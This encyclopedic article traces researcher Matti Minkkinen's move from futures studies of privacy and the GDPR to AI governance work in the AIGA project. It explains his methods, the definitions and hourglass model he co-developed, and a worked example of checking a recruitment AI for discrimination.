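# Matti Minkkinen: from futures studies to AI governance research at the University of Turku

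## Education and first studies of privacy, to 2017

Matti Minkkinen is a Finnish researcher at the University of Turku. He trained in futures studies, which examines possible, probable and preferable futures and how people imagine and use them in the present. After his doctorate in 2020, he left that field for information systems science, the study of how organisations build, use and manage information technology. He now researches AI governance, the rules, processes and tools that keep an organisation's use of artificial intelligence lawful, ethical and in line with its aims.

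In his doctoral dissertation, *A breathless race for breathing space* (2020), Minkkinen recalled that he first studied sociology at the London School of Economics, where he became interested in the effects of new technologies on society. He then took a master's degree in European thought at University College London, which strengthened his interest in critical theory and the role of culture. Back in Finland, he took a second master's degree, in futures studies, at Turku.

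Futures studies intrigued him, but he was "never fully convinced" that producing forecasts or polishing scenario methods was a fruitful role for academics in the field. He turned to critical futures studies, the study of the assumptions and power relations behind statements about the future. He thought this branch was highly promising but only sporadically developed. By 2020 he had used and taught it for six years at Turku, where he was a researcher at the Finland Futures Research Centre and taught in the international master's programme. He also co-edited *Coolest Student Papers at Finland Futures Research Centre 2015–2016* (2016) with Höyssä, Aalto and colleagues. Sirkka Heinonen and Burkhard Auffermann, both members of the centre, supervised his doctorate, and Auffermann had already supervised his master's thesis.

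### The master's thesis: what ordinary people expect of privacy

A scenario is a story of how one possible future could come about. Scenario builders usually start from a question and a date, choose the forces they expect to matter most, assume different directions for those forces and write out where each combination leads. The futures researcher Mika Mannermaa sketched three surveillance societies, dominated respectively by the state, the market and civil society. The choice of forces strongly affects the resulting scenarios. In his master's thesis, *Images of the future of privacy* (2013), Minkkinen asked scenario builders to state why they choose particular forces and how they alter them.

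In the thesis, Minkkinen studied images of the future. Unlike a scenario, an image of the future describes a later state of affairs but not how it comes about. People also already hold such images, whereas experts construct scenarios. He took his reason for studying them from a model by the sociologists Wendell Bell and James Mau, in which people's values and their beliefs about the past, the present and cause and effect shape their image of the future. That image influences their decisions and therefore their actions, which combine with outside factors such as population and technology to produce a new present, about which people form new beliefs. Even a badly mistaken image can therefore have real consequences. Minkkinen set his horizon at 2050. He conceded that little of value can be said about technology so far ahead, but a nearer date would have limited him to futures that current institutions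 and habits of thought allow.

Minkkinen also needed to explain what privacy is and what makes it change. He defined it as a social institution, a set of norms about the flow of information and about access to people within the groups they belong to. For example, what a patient tells a doctor should not reach the patient's employer. These norms keep the groups separate, so a person can belong to many of them without answering to any single one for everything.

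The "privacy dynamics" model in the thesis traces a privacy threat, starting with an actor (a company, a government or another individual) who has an interest such as profit, security or curiosity. A technological system enables the actor to adopt a practice such as collecting or sharing data. The affected individual judges the practice by the norms he or she has absorbed and feels a violation if it conflicts with them. That person may then change habits to live with the practice, resist it locally (for instance, by joining a register that blocks direct marketing) or campaign against it. Campaigning can influence the actor or the law, and the law can restrict or forbid the practice.

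In this model, privacy can be violated without anyone feeling violated, because covert data processing can break a group's norms unnoticed. Technology threatens privacy only when some actor has an interest in using it, but Minkkinen did not think it neutral in practice. Nobody can realistically delete information for good once it has entered a massive networked database, so such databases favour uses that threaten privacy, while cryptography favours uses that protect it.

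The evidence came from three focus groups that met in April and May 2012 in Finland (10 people), Germany (6) and Israel (12). They were part of PRACTIS, a European Commission-funded project on privacy and emerging technologies. The project began in January 2010 with research centres from six countries, according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's research database. The participants, 17 men and 11 women, were neither experts nor activists in the field, but highly educated people were over-represented. Each group discussed four rounds of open questions, each lasting about half an hour. Minkkinen coded every participant's remarks, looked for the themes on which they disagreed and sorted the 28 people into four clusters. He used five criteria: what privacy is and does, what threatens it, who should protect it, by what means, and whether individuals really control it.

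For each cluster, Minkkinen then composed an ideal type, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately pure version of a phenomenon. Each was a somewhat exaggerated image of the future that no participant held in exactly that form, and he gave each one a name.

| Cluster | People | Who should protect privacy | Individual control | Image of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalists | 12 | The individual | Illusory | Drift to low privacy |
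| Pragmatists | 5 | Individual and society | Real | Continuity and benign evolution |
| Individualists | 4 | The individual | Real | Privatised privacy and an uncertain future |
| Collectivists | 7 | Society, mainly through regulation | Real | Responsible future or moral decline |

The largest cluster is also the most pessimistic. The table shows that its members made individuals responsible for their own privacy but believed that individuals have no real control over it, which may explain their pessimism.

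To take the images apart Minkkinen used causal layered analysis, a method that the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah developed. The analyst reads a belief about the future at four depths:

1. The litany is the issue as people commonly state it, with no connections drawn. Privacy is already lost, because the state and the big companies know everything.
2. The system layer contains the social, economic and technical causes, such as a growing network of cameras and the growing power of those who run it.
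3. The worldview is the ideology that makes those causes seem reasonable, for example the belief that cameras protect society against terrorism.
4. The myth or metaphor is a shared story to which people are deeply committed, often without being able to put it into words.

The analyst moves back and forth between the layers, because the deeper ones determine what counts as a problem at the surface. Loss of privacy, for example, troubles people only in a culture that values privacy. The deeper layers also take longer to change.

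In the "drift to low privacy", a private company in 2050 runs a huge databank on people's movements, shopping and leisure, and sells the contents. This came about voluntarily, as young people shared freely, companies offered discounts, and each new disclosure became the standard for the next. Minkkinen placed everyday surveillance and the behaviour of the young on the litany layer, and the slow growth of data banks on the system layer. He called the worldview the tyranny of the normal, in which companies are active while individuals and governments are passive. The bottom layer held the frog that stays in the water as it heats up, individuals as driftwood, and Cassandra, whose true warnings nobody believed. The people in this cluster expected most of their contemporaries to go on valuing privacy but lose it anyway, which the frog story explains fairly well.

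Of the four images, Minkkinen judged the individualistic ones fatalistic and the collectivistic ones somewhat utopian. He criticized all four for taking too little account of developments already under way and for setting the individual against "society" as though society were a single block.

Minkkinen used Inayatullah's method but not his philosophy, in which language constitutes reality. He adopted critical realism, the position that social structures and mechanisms exist whatever people say about them, and used the layers only as a tool for studying perceptions. Inayatullah intended the analysis to take place in dialogue with the people concerned, but Minkkinen worked from transcripts of discussions held for a different purpose and, as he put it, had to imagine the dialogue. The two lower layers are therefore largely his own interpretation, and he acknowledged that another reader could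 find other myths in the same material.

### Scenarios from institutions instead of trends

Minkkinen left one part of the model almost empty in his thesis. He wrote that describing how privacy law and norms change was an enormous task, and he set it aside. Two years later, he proposed a way to approach it in *Futures of privacy protection* (Minkkinen, 2015), an article in the journal *Futures*.

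Minkkinen criticized earlier scenario studies of privacy for concentrating on broad trends and technology forecasts while leaving their claims about causes implicit. Such a scenario might have sensors becoming cheaper and privacy shrinking, with no account of whose decisions led from one to the other. If privacy protection is a social institution, its future depends on the people who make and contest the rules about acceptable uses of data. The timing and order of events then matter as well as the direction of a trend. He built on the theory of gradual institutional change, in which rules shift as actors struggle over them.

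His framework has three stages. The researcher first outlines the dynamics of privacy protection, then traces its history and constructs a causal narrative, and finally writes scenarios that continue the narrative as plausible chains of events. The second stage relies on process tracing, a method from political science in which the researcher uses documents to reconstruct, step by step, how an initial situation led to an outcome. In his slides for a talk in December 2015, *Process tracing as a basis for issue-based scenarios*, Minkkinen used the European Union's data protection reform, then still under negotiation, as his case. He proposed reading policy papers and responses to public consultations to find out which arguments became influential, when and why.

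In a short example from the slides, Europe's economic and security problems continue, and politicians and security actors push privacy aside. Then a data breach affects millions of people, and the loss of trust forces companies to attend to privacy. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier events would miss the later ones. Each step also involves somebody who might choose differently, and Minkkinen saw the approach as a practical way to show decision-makers where they can influence the process.

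Minkkinen himself acknowledged five years later that the framework has serious drawbacks. The first two stages may take a rigorous researcher months or even years, which hardly suits pragmatic scenario work. Readers can easily mistake the results for predictions. The framework also has no means of dealing with new phenomena, so he recommended combining it with more creative methods. The time horizon has to be fairly short as well. In the thesis he had chosen 2050 to get away from present institutions, whereas the 2015 framework is rigorous because it stays close to them.

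### Four metaphors for privacy

Minkkinen and his two supervisors, Auffermann and Heinonen, then returned to the 2012 focus groups. In *Framing the future of privacy* (2017), an exploratory study of how non-experts understand privacy in a future society, they constructed four metaphors. In the first, privacy is the dodo, a species that humans are driving to extinction. In the second, it is the hemline, which keeps changing with fashion and which people handle pragmatically. In the third, personal data is savings, a currency that each person looks after individually, and some people have more privacy than others. In the fourth, privacy is the foundations of our home, which everyone needs and a democracy has to safeguard. The four metaphors correspond closely to the clusters in the thesis, with the dodo matching the fundamentalists and the foundations matching the collectivists.

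The more important advance was in method, because the three authors tied each layer of causal layered analysis to a specific text, set of questions or theory. They treated the raw text of the discussions as the litany. They split the system layer into six questions, five of them close to the criteria of the thesis and the sixth about how privacy develops over time, and grouped the participants by their answers. For the worldview layer they used four ways of seeing social relations from the anthropologist Mary Douglas's cultural theory: individualism, hierarchy, egalitarianism and fatalism. For the metaphor layer they used George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor maps one field of experience onto another. The analysis still relies heavily on interpretation, but a reader can now see which question each interpretation answers.

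Two worries recurred in the discussions: whether individuals can have any control over a future that seems to dominate them, and whether they can trust collective means of protection. In his later commentary on the article, Minkkinen distinguished two meanings of "empowering" citizens. One is to give people tools to manage their own data, a model many scholars doubt. The other is to give them influence over the shape of the digital society, which he considered clearly necessary.

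Three conversations among 28 people are too few to show how common any of these metaphors is. People with no interest in privacy are unlikely to spend two hours discussing it, and no "unconcerned" cluster appeared. Comparisons between the countries are also unreliable, because the Finnish group ran out of time for a question on individual and collective protection. Translation is a more awkward problem for a study of metaphor, because Minkkinen had worked from non-professional English versions of the German and Hebrew discussions and had warned in the thesis against relying on their exact wording. The conversations also took place a year before Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, which may well have changed how people talk about privacy.

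Even a study this small can show that non-experts frame privacy in several distinct ways and what each implies, which is all Minkkinen and colleagues set out to do. Because each of the four metaphors brings out some aspects of privacy, they did not choose a best one. They wanted all four, and the non-experts who hold them, included in the public debate about what kind of digital society is desirable.

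## Anticipatory storylines and the doctorate, 2018 to 2020

The reform of European Union data protection law, which Minkkinen had used as an example in 2015, became the main case of his doctorate. It replaced a 1995 directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and public bodies process personal data. The European Commission held a stakeholder conference in May 2009 and public consultations in December 2009 and January 2011, then proposed the regulation in January 2012. After heavy lobbying, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a text in December 2015. The Parliament adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable in May 2018.

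### Two stories about the digital future

An anticipatory storyline is a short narrative about the future that an actor uses to influence a present decision, such as the wording of a law. In *Making the future by using the future* (*New Media & Society*, 2019), Minkkinen studied the storylines that organisations put to the Commission in the two consultations. He chose this early phase because the rules were still undecided and many organisations were describing the privacy framework they wanted. He preferred documents to interviews because lobbyists had written the documents during the process, whereas interviewees would have had to reconstruct their arguments years later.

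Minkkinen sorted the responses with concept maps, diagrams that show how the ideas in a text connect. The maps let him derive categories from the material, but he found that large maps quickly become too complex to handle. He also compared the assumptions behind the arguments, such as whether an organisation thought the future depended on its own actions, powerful others or forces beyond human influence. From this he constructed two ideal types, each the storyline of a "discourse coalition", a group of actors who make sense of an issue in a similar way.

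The industry coalition started from the premise that a digital economy was already on its way and that Europe's competitiveness depended on it. It held that this economy could flourish only if people trusted it, and it valued privacy as a means of building that trust. It also held that prescriptive legal rules stood in the way of "real" privacy, so industry organisations asked for liberalised markets and self-regulation. This demand depends on the claim about the future, because if a good digital future will emerge once people trust it, detailed legislation can only delay it.

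Civil society and consumer organisations started from the threat of mass surveillance. In their storyline, privacy and human dignity will be lost unless strict regulation rescues them. The industry coalition discussed criminal data breaches and the worries of individual users, while the civil society organisations were mostly concerned with surveillance as a system, which can give companies and states power over people who never notice it.

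Minkkinen concluded that the civil society storyline was relatively successful because policymakers found it more plausible. He used "plausibility" to mean how convincing a particular audience finds a story, whatever its objective probability. Regulators were the heroes of this story, which circulated while they were rewriting the rules. It also matched a narrative of privacy in danger that newspapers had repeated for two decades. And it suited what the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen calls Eurolegalism, a trend in which formal EU-level rules replace older regulation built on trust.

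The consultation responses are good evidence of what organisations asked for and which futures they invoked, but much weaker evidence that those futures changed the law. In the model Minkkinen used, institutions change when competing ideas appear, decision-makers select some of them, and the selected ideas become lasting rules. The responses document the first step. Much of the selection came later, as the Commission drafted its proposal and the Parliament and the Council negotiated over thousands of amendments. Minkkinen left those years out because covering them would have required an in-depth study of how the EU institutions work.

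Other causes could have produced strict rules without a storyline. In December 2009, the Treaty of Lisbon made the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights legally binding, including its right to data protection. Minkkinen himself called the treaty an important enabler of the reform. Edward Snowden's disclosures came in 2013, before the Parliament voted on the draft. The explanation may also be circular, since whichever storyline prevails will look plausible afterwards. Minkkinen partly avoids this problem by pointing to two trends, legalism and the narrative of endangered privacy, that observers can identify independently of the outcome.

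To show influence, a researcher would have to trace an argument from a consultation response through a draft and an amendment to the final text, then use internal papers or interviews to find out whether officials had taken it from that response. Minkkinen had recommended this kind of process tracing in 2015. Hildén's (2019) doctoral dissertation at the University of Helsinki, *The Politics of Datafication*, was devoted to lobbyists' influence on the same reform. Minkkinen's article explains why the civil society story suited its moment more convincingly than it shows that the story changed the outcome.

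### What lies beneath a statement about the future

Minkkinen next turned from the lobbyists to the policymakers. Minkkinen's *The anatomy of plausible futures in policy processes* (2019) contains a framework for taking apart what officials write about the future. It has three layers:

1. Specific expectations are explicit statements about what will happen.
2. The generic storyline is a plot that recurs across many subjects, such as ecological crisis, technological optimism or successful institutional reform.
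3. Futures consciousness is the general way in which someone relates to the future, whatever the topic.

In 2010, for example, the Commission wrote that technology was constantly changing how people use personal data and that the new rules should "stand the test of time". This statement combines a specific expectation with an aim. The plot behind it is institutional reform, in which determined policy brings about a good result. That plot rests on a deeper assumption that legislators can plan for the future by setting strong rules today.

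The third layer comes from *The five dimensions of Futures Consciousness* (2018), which Minkkinen wrote with Sanna Ahvenharju, a futures researcher at Turku, and the psychologist Fanny Lalot. According to her doctoral dissertation, *Futures Consciousness as a Human Anticipatory Capacity* (2022), Ahvenharju had the idea, led the work and wrote about half of the text. Futures researchers had long agreed that awareness of the future matters but had done little to define it. The three authors reviewed six neighbouring concepts, among them future orientation and futures literacy, collected 12 existing lists of characteristics and reduced them to five dimensions. They suggested that the five apply in every culture, though people may combine them very differently.

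Minkkinen tested the framework on two cases, data protection and Finland's concept for comprehensive security, under which public authorities, businesses and voluntary organisations prepare together for threats to the vital functions of society. For data protection, he used the Commission's policy papers of 2010 and 2012. For comprehensive security, he used a 2017 report from the Prime Minister's Office on 15 "drivers of change" that Finnish ministries expected to shape the country until the 2030s. The table gives the results from his earlier conference version, *Making Sense of Using the Future* (2018).

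| Dimension | What it covers | EU data protection | Finnish comprehensive security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time perspective | How far people look ahead, and how they link past, present and future | The present and recent past | To 2030 |
| Agency beliefs | Whether they think they can influence the future | Regulators act, but in reaction to change | Powerful outside forces and limited agency |
| Openness to alternatives | Whether they consider more than one future | Three policy options, close to existing law | An expected future and alternatives to it |
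| Systems perception | Whether they see how things connect | Complex data flows, few other connections | Broad drivers, without the links between them |
| Concern for others | Whether they consider people beyond their own group | Fundamental rights in the EU, high standards worldwide | Finland's survival, some global responsibility for the climate |

The Finnish report has a crisis plot, while the Commission's papers have a reform plot. In both, the future is less open than it first appears. The Commission compared three degrees of intervention, from minor amendments to centralisation at EU level, but described the advance of technology and globalisation as more or less inevitable. The Finnish officials gave each driver an expected future and three or four alternatives, but most of these were better or worse versions of the same trend. Minkkinen also questioned whether preparedness is an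 adequate response to climate change, since preparing for the consequences does not address the causes.

He acknowledged that the contrast comes largely from the documents' different functions. The Finnish report describes pressures that policy must respond to, while the Commission's papers propose a response. The contrast may therefore reflect the types of document more than the policy fields. He drew the link to comprehensive security himself, as the Finnish report does not make it explicitly.

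Futures consciousness is also difficult to apply to policy papers because its five dimensions describe a capacity of people. The wording of a policy paper reflects compromise and official style as well as its writers' outlooks. Ahvenharju, Lalot, Minkkinen and others later developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure futures consciousness in individuals, but tests of it do not show that the dimensions work equally well on documents. The framework is easier to defend as a checklist for the people who write such documents, and Minkkinen suggested using it in workshops with policymakers.

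### Critical-analytical futures studies and the CASIL method

Minkkinen's dissertation, *A breathless race for breathing space*, is dated 15 May 2020. It consists of five articles, published between 2015 and 2019, and a long summary in which he builds a common theory for them. He called his approach critical-analytical futures studies. In his view, critical futures researchers who concentrate on assumptions can lose sight of history. He therefore added explanations based on causal mechanisms (the chains of actions and events that produce a particular outcome) and on people's own projects (the futures they are trying to bring about).

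Researchers who follow this approach study how people use ideas of the future in the present. They do not make predictions, because the same mechanism can have different results in different circumstances. The approach is also openly committed to reducing avoidable suffering and helping people flourish.

Much of the theory comes from cultural political economy, a framework by the social scientists Ngai-Ling Sum and Bob Jessop. The social world is too complex for anyone to grasp whole, so people simplify it. They do so through institutions and through imaginaries, shared ways of picturing the social world that shape what people expect and how they act. An imaginary need not mention the future at all. The belief that individuals can look after their own data, for instance, affects future privacy law even when nobody makes a forecast. Imaginaries and institutions shape each other over time,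 and Minkkinen devised a four-stage method, CASIL, to study how:

1. Context: the researcher establishes the history of an institution and finds a moment when its rules came into question.
2. Actor storylines: the researcher identifies the explicit narratives with which the actors tried to persuade one another.
3. Imaginaries: the researcher looks for the mostly unspoken pictures of the world beneath those narratives, using causal layered analysis, the three-layer framework or the five dimensions.
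4. Latents: the researcher looks for possibilities that the situation already contains but that nobody has yet realised.

The GDPR, for example, allows collective lawsuits, which campaigners could use to shift the law's emphasis from individual consent to the protection of everyone without amending it. Such possibilities are the least certain part of the method. Minkkinen admitted that nobody can observe them directly or confirm afterwards that an unused possibility existed, and that a list of them may be incomplete. He also described the storylines as snapshots, because actors keep reworking their ideas. The method includes no full analysis of economic and political power, which he left for later research. This is a serious gap in a study of lobbying, since a company's money and access may matter more than its storyline.

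### Continued growth and tragic loss

Taking his studies together, Minkkinen found two rival imaginaries in the European debate. One, continued growth, is an epic of progress in which technology brings prosperity as long as institutions allow it. In this view, privacy rules help keep the digital economy stable, so policymakers should adjust them for the greatest benefit, and changes in privacy are a harmless part of cultural evolution. This imaginary includes the industry storyline and the hemline and savings metaphors from the focus groups.

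Tragic loss is a story of approaching catastrophe. Surveillance is transforming the relations between citizens, companies and the state, and the task is to delay the collapse of important values as long as possible. Individuals cannot solve the problem alone in a society based on surveillance. The dodo metaphor expresses this imaginary most directly.

EU policymakers steer between the two, and Minkkinen saw their position as a third imaginary with Europe as its potential hero, offering a humanistic alternative to American commercialism and the Chinese one-party state. The EU needs economic success to be heard in the world and a commitment to rights as the substance of its message. He expected the resulting law to contain elements of the first two imaginaries, and legal scholars' reactions fit that reading. Paul De Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou called the GDPR a "cause for celebration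 for human rights", whereas Peter Blume called it a "monster text" that gives people no real power over their data.

The evidence for this picture is uneven. Minkkinen acknowledged that the focus groups, the consultation responses and the Commission's papers come from different contexts and are not directly comparable views of the same process. One focus group met in Israel, outside the EU. All the material dates from 2009 to 2012, before Snowden's disclosures and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target political advertising. He argued that deep-seated ideas change more slowly than the news, and that people have announced the death of privacy in much the same terms for decades. This is a fair defence of the imaginaries as recurring patterns, but it does not establish how strong each of them was by 2020, and he conceded that they needed re-examining because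 of advances in predictive analytics.

### Privacy as breathing space

Neither the growth storyline nor the loss storyline includes a positive vision of private life in a good digital society. Minkkinen proposed one element of such a vision, privacy as breathing space for futures. His argument starts from everyday life, where people imagine what they might do, try things out and change their minds. Companies and authorities now use records of people's past behaviour to predict what they will do, and act on the predictions, for example by recommending a product or nudging someone towards a choice. Whoever controls the system thus takes over part of the work of anticipating a person's future, and surveillance in general tends to make behaviour more conventional. Privacy rules limit such practices and leave people room to experiment.

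Privacy also benefits society as a whole, because people often need to try out new ideas with a few others they trust before making them public. Without privacy, fewer alternatives reach public debate, including the debate about privacy law itself. Minkkinen claimed that privacy spreads anticipation among many people and keeps open the possibility of futures that break with present trends. He did not claim that more privacy makes people think more about the future, since predictive surveillance is also intensely focused on it.

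His argument is conceptual and draws on philosophers, legal scholars and social theorists. None of the five articles measured whether people under surveillance imagine fewer futures or more conventional ones. In some passages he stated that surveillance disrupts everyday anticipation, but in another he wrote only that it "may" do so. He also noted that people can resist surveillance systems or use them for their own purposes.

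Minkkinen also considered the obvious objection that people already live without privacy in many ways, and most would not call their lives dystopian, so they might as well accept this and enjoy the benefits. He answered that the readers of a dissertation are unlikely to be the people whom surveillance harms most. Marginalised groups may face persecution in undemocratic states, and discrimination at work or targeted payday loans in democratic ones. He added that problems such as climate change require social innovations, which people are unlikely to produce without breathing space. The first answer is stronger because it rests on identifiable harms, while the second depends on a link between privacy and imagination that he had not tested.

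### Regulating surveillance or taming its roots

Privacy advocates face a strategic choice. One option is to press for tighter regulation of surveillance, which the public and policymakers readily understand. Minkkinen considered regulation necessary but feared an arms race in which data companies keep finding ways around each new rule. Supervision can also lead to more surveillance. When Finland expanded the powers of its Security Intelligence Service, the service wanted to run security checks on the members of parliament who were to oversee it.

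The alternative is to tame what drives surveillance. For Minkkinen, this included the conviction that more information is always better, the pursuit of growth and competitiveness, and the habit of treating the future as something to calculate and plan. He also included privacy self-management, the principle that individuals protect themselves by reading notices and giving consent. The scholar Gordon Hull calls it a "successful failure" because it fails to protect privacy but teaches people that protecting it is their own responsibility.

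Attacking these roots is risky. Evidence-based policy and scholarship also depend on the belief in more information, and many privacy advocates see themselves as defenders of individual control. A campaign against these ideas may seem implausible, drive away allies and at worst damage useful institutions. But an imaginary that everyone finds plausible is unlikely to change much.

Minkkinen saw no simple answer. He recommended making precise criticisms when the rules are open to change, and offering solutions where possible. He also recommended a movement that includes both moderates and radicals. People who want different digital societies could then act together, with "future privacy" as their common cause.

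## The AIGA project and AI governance in organisations, 2020 to 2023

Soon after Minkkinen completed his dissertation, the University of Turku started Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA), a research project on how organisations can use AI responsibly. Its main funder was Business Finland, the Finnish government's agency for innovation funding and trade promotion. The project ran from 1 August 2020 to 31 December 2022, according to the University of Helsinki's record of its own part in it, *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing*. The University of Turku's project page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, gives the total budget as about 4.25 million euros, while its funding announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, gives about 4.5 million. The two pages also list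 slightly different partners, so the figures may come from different stages of planning.

Both lists include the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration and four technology and consulting firms: DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions, Solita and Talent Base. OP Financial Group, a large Finnish bank and insurer, had joined by April 2022. The project's aims were to develop governance practices with the partners and to find out how companies could sell those practices as products and services.

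Matti Mäntymäki, an associate professor of information systems science at Turku School of Economics, was the project's principal investigator. He co-wrote every paper by Minkkinen listed on *Responsible AI and AI governance*, his research group's theme page at the University of Turku. Teemu Birkstedt, a professor of practice, worked on turning ethical principles into organisational routines and later wrote his doctoral thesis, *Governing artificial intelligence*, on that subject (Birkstedt, 2024). Mika Viljanen, an associate professor of law, contributed knowledge of existing rules that applied to AI, such as discrimination law. Markus Zimmer, a postdoctoral researcher at Leuphana University Lüneburg in Germany and a visiting scholar at Turku, studied digital transformation and had worked in IT and management consulting.

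Minkkinen moved gradually into information systems. In 2021 he was already publishing with Mäntymäki and Zimmer on the European Union's plans for AI, and by April 2022 he was a senior researcher in information systems at Turku School of Economics. The university repository's record of a 2022 paper, *Defining organizational AI governance* by Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, still lists the Finland Futures Research Centre beside information systems science and law. The record does not show which author belonged to which unit, but the centre was probably listed as Minkkinen's affiliation, since he had worked there for years. His University of Turku publication list, *Matti Minkkinen*, includes an article on Finland's policy foresight system from as late as 2023.

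### Defining AI governance

By 2021, companies and public bodies had published many ethical principles for AI, but a principle such as fairness does not specify who should test a bank's credit model, when, or against what standard. *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen, Birkstedt and Viljanen, 2022) proposed a definition to help organisations put such principles into practice. It defined AI governance as a system of rules, practices, processes and technological tools with which an organisation keeps its use of AI in line with its own strategies, objectives and values, with the law, and with the principles of ethical AI that it follows.

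In the definition, "system" means that the elements have to work together. For example, a test for bias has to lead to a decision by someone with authority. The authors included technological tools, such as software that detects bias or explains a model's output, because earlier definitions had left them out. "Use" covers the whole life of an AI system, from the first idea to its retirement. The three kinds of alignment can conflict, and the organisation then has to weigh them against one another.

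Johannes Schneider and colleagues had earlier defined AI governance for businesses in terms of strategies and objectives, but largely omitted ethics and regulation. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had aimed at "the highest standards of behavior" without making clear what those standards require. Most other definitions concerned governments and international bodies.

The four authors also placed AI governance among organisations' existing forms of governance. They treated it as part of corporate governance and, because AI systems are IT systems, part of IT governance. It overlaps only partly with data governance, which covers what goes into and comes out of an AI system but not necessarily the model in between. Recognising these overlaps helps organisations avoid duplicating work. For example, a company that already controls access to its customer data does not need a second procedure when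 it trains a model on that data. The authors thought that IT governance might eventually absorb AI governance entirely, but that systems which learn and change needed separate tools for the time being.

The last clause of the definition has a weakness. If AI only has to meet the organisation's own principles, an organisation with undemanding principles can satisfy the clause easily, and only the law sets a firm minimum. In 2023 Birkstedt, Minkkinen, Anushree Tandon and Mäntymäki published a working definition that removed the restriction to the organisation's own principles and added the requirements of stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in how the organisation uses AI. It also leaves out the earlier mention of technological tools.

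### The hourglass model

A definition does not tell anyone what to do on Monday morning. The same four researchers supplied that part in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), which they revised in February 2023. Their hourglass model has three layers, and requirements pass through them like sand:

1. The environmental layer contains demands from outside. The authors ranked them roughly from most to least binding: legislation, ethical principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors.
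2. The organisational layer is the narrow middle. Managers decide what the organisation wants AI for (strategic alignment), and which values it will observe and how much risk it will accept (value alignment).
3. The AI system layer is where developers and other staff put these decisions into practice in each system.

Some requirements in the hourglass model skip the middle layer, as when a law directly prescribes the documentation for a system. Information also travels upwards, unlike sand in an hourglass. Managers need reports from each system to keep an overview of them all, and the organisation can try to influence regulators and other outsiders.

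Most of the detail is in the bottom layer, which has eight components. An appendix breaks them down into 67 numbered tasks.

| Component | Tasks | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 16 | Register each system, define its purpose and users, then test, approve and monitor it |
| Algorithms | 14 | Do much the same for each algorithm inside a system |
| Data operations | 9 | Check the sources, quality and hidden assumptions of the data |
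| Risk and impacts | 9 | Assess possible harm, including discrimination, and reduce it |
| Transparency, explainability and contestability | 5 | Find out what people need to know and let them challenge decisions |
| Accountability and ownership | 3 | Appoint a head of AI and an owner for each system and algorithm |
| Development and operations | 3 | Set up workflows and sign-offs, and connect them to other governance |
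| Compliance | 8 | Identify the relevant law, involve lawyers in design and review the result |

The authors tied the tasks to a four-stage life cycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): design and model building, verification, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Six of the components have tasks throughout the cycle, but most of the work on accountability and development comes at the start, because someone has to be made responsible before the system exists. The authors regarded design as a critical stage because a team that discovers a legal obstacle only after building a system may lose its whole investment.

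The framework prescribes two kinds of checking once a system is in use. Monitoring tracks chosen measures and raises an alarm when one crosses a threshold. "Health checks" are regular, broader reviews that also cover whether the system's purpose, users and legal environment have changed, and whether the monitoring is still adequate.

### One requirement followed through the layers

Suppose a Finnish company wants software to rank job applicants without discriminating. The requirement not to discriminate comes from the environmental layer. According to the framework's appendix, Finnish equality law forbids less favourable treatment on grounds such as age, nationality, language, religion or disability, even when it results from an apparently neutral rule. An employer can justify a difference in treatment only if the law requires it, or if the aim is acceptable and the means are proportionate.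 The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, classifies software that handles job applications as high-risk and imposes stricter duties on it. Fairness guidelines and the prospect of bad publicity put further pressure on the company.

At the organisational layer, the company's managers decide what part the software should play in hiring and how much risk of unfair rejection they will tolerate. They might require a recruiter to read every application, however low the software ranks it.

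The work then moves to the AI system layer. The company appoints a system owner (task 55), who has the relevant laws identified (task 60) and possible harms assessed before development begins (task 40). The team next looks for proxies, data that stand in for a protected characteristic (task 32). *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us*, the University of Turku's 2022 interview with the researchers, describes an American CV-screening system that rated applicants highest if they were called Jared and played lacrosse. Deleting the names from such data would still leave lacrosse, which could also act as a proxy.

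Ethical and legal experts help test the algorithm for biased results (task 41), and the company documents that the system's output complies with discrimination law (task 43). Lawyers assess compliance again before anyone approves the system for use (task 65). After that, staff monitor its effects on applicants (task 47) and review them regularly (task 48). If older applicants start to fall in the ranking for no good reason, the owner has to act, and the managers learn that their policy is not working.

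None of these tasks specifies how large a difference between groups is acceptable, or which of several competing measures of fairness to use. The system owner chooses the measures and checks them against the company's own values and tolerance for risk. Mäntymäki and colleagues intended this, and called the framework "value-agnostic". It establishes who has to decide and what they must write down, which is useful when a complaint arrives, but the people whose conduct it is meant to govern still make the hardest ethical choice.

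Third-party software is another difficulty, because a company that licenses a ranking tool may have no access to its algorithm. Under the framework, the company should then review whatever documentation it has and decide whether using the tool would exceed its risk tolerance or break the law. A careful company could still miss a bias that only the vendor can find.

### How well the model has been tried

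Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with companies that use AI or advise on it, and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. They did not name the company, but according to the University of Turku interview, the researchers had tried out their tools with OP Financial Group and the Finnish Tax Administration. They also did not say how they ran the test, how long it lasted, which systems it covered or what changed as a result. The test is therefore some evidence that practitioners could understand the model, but it does not show that the model prevents discrimination or other harm, that its benefits outweigh the work of 67 tasks, or that a small firm could manage it. Mäntymäki and colleagues described the model as an overview that needed further work, and called for detailed case studies comparing how organisations govern AI.

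They also checked each element against the proposed AI Act, which negotiators were still changing. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024.

Researchers outside AIGA have since considered using the framework to comply with that law. In a 2025 conference paper, *AI Governance*, Burns, Edelberg and colleagues looked for a governance model for DYNAMO, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools to help sectors such as healthcare, energy and marine transport withstand cyberattacks. They had planned to build their own model until they found AIGA's. After comparing AIGA's publications with guidance on the Act, they concluded that the task list offered excellent guidance and a strong foundation for compliance.

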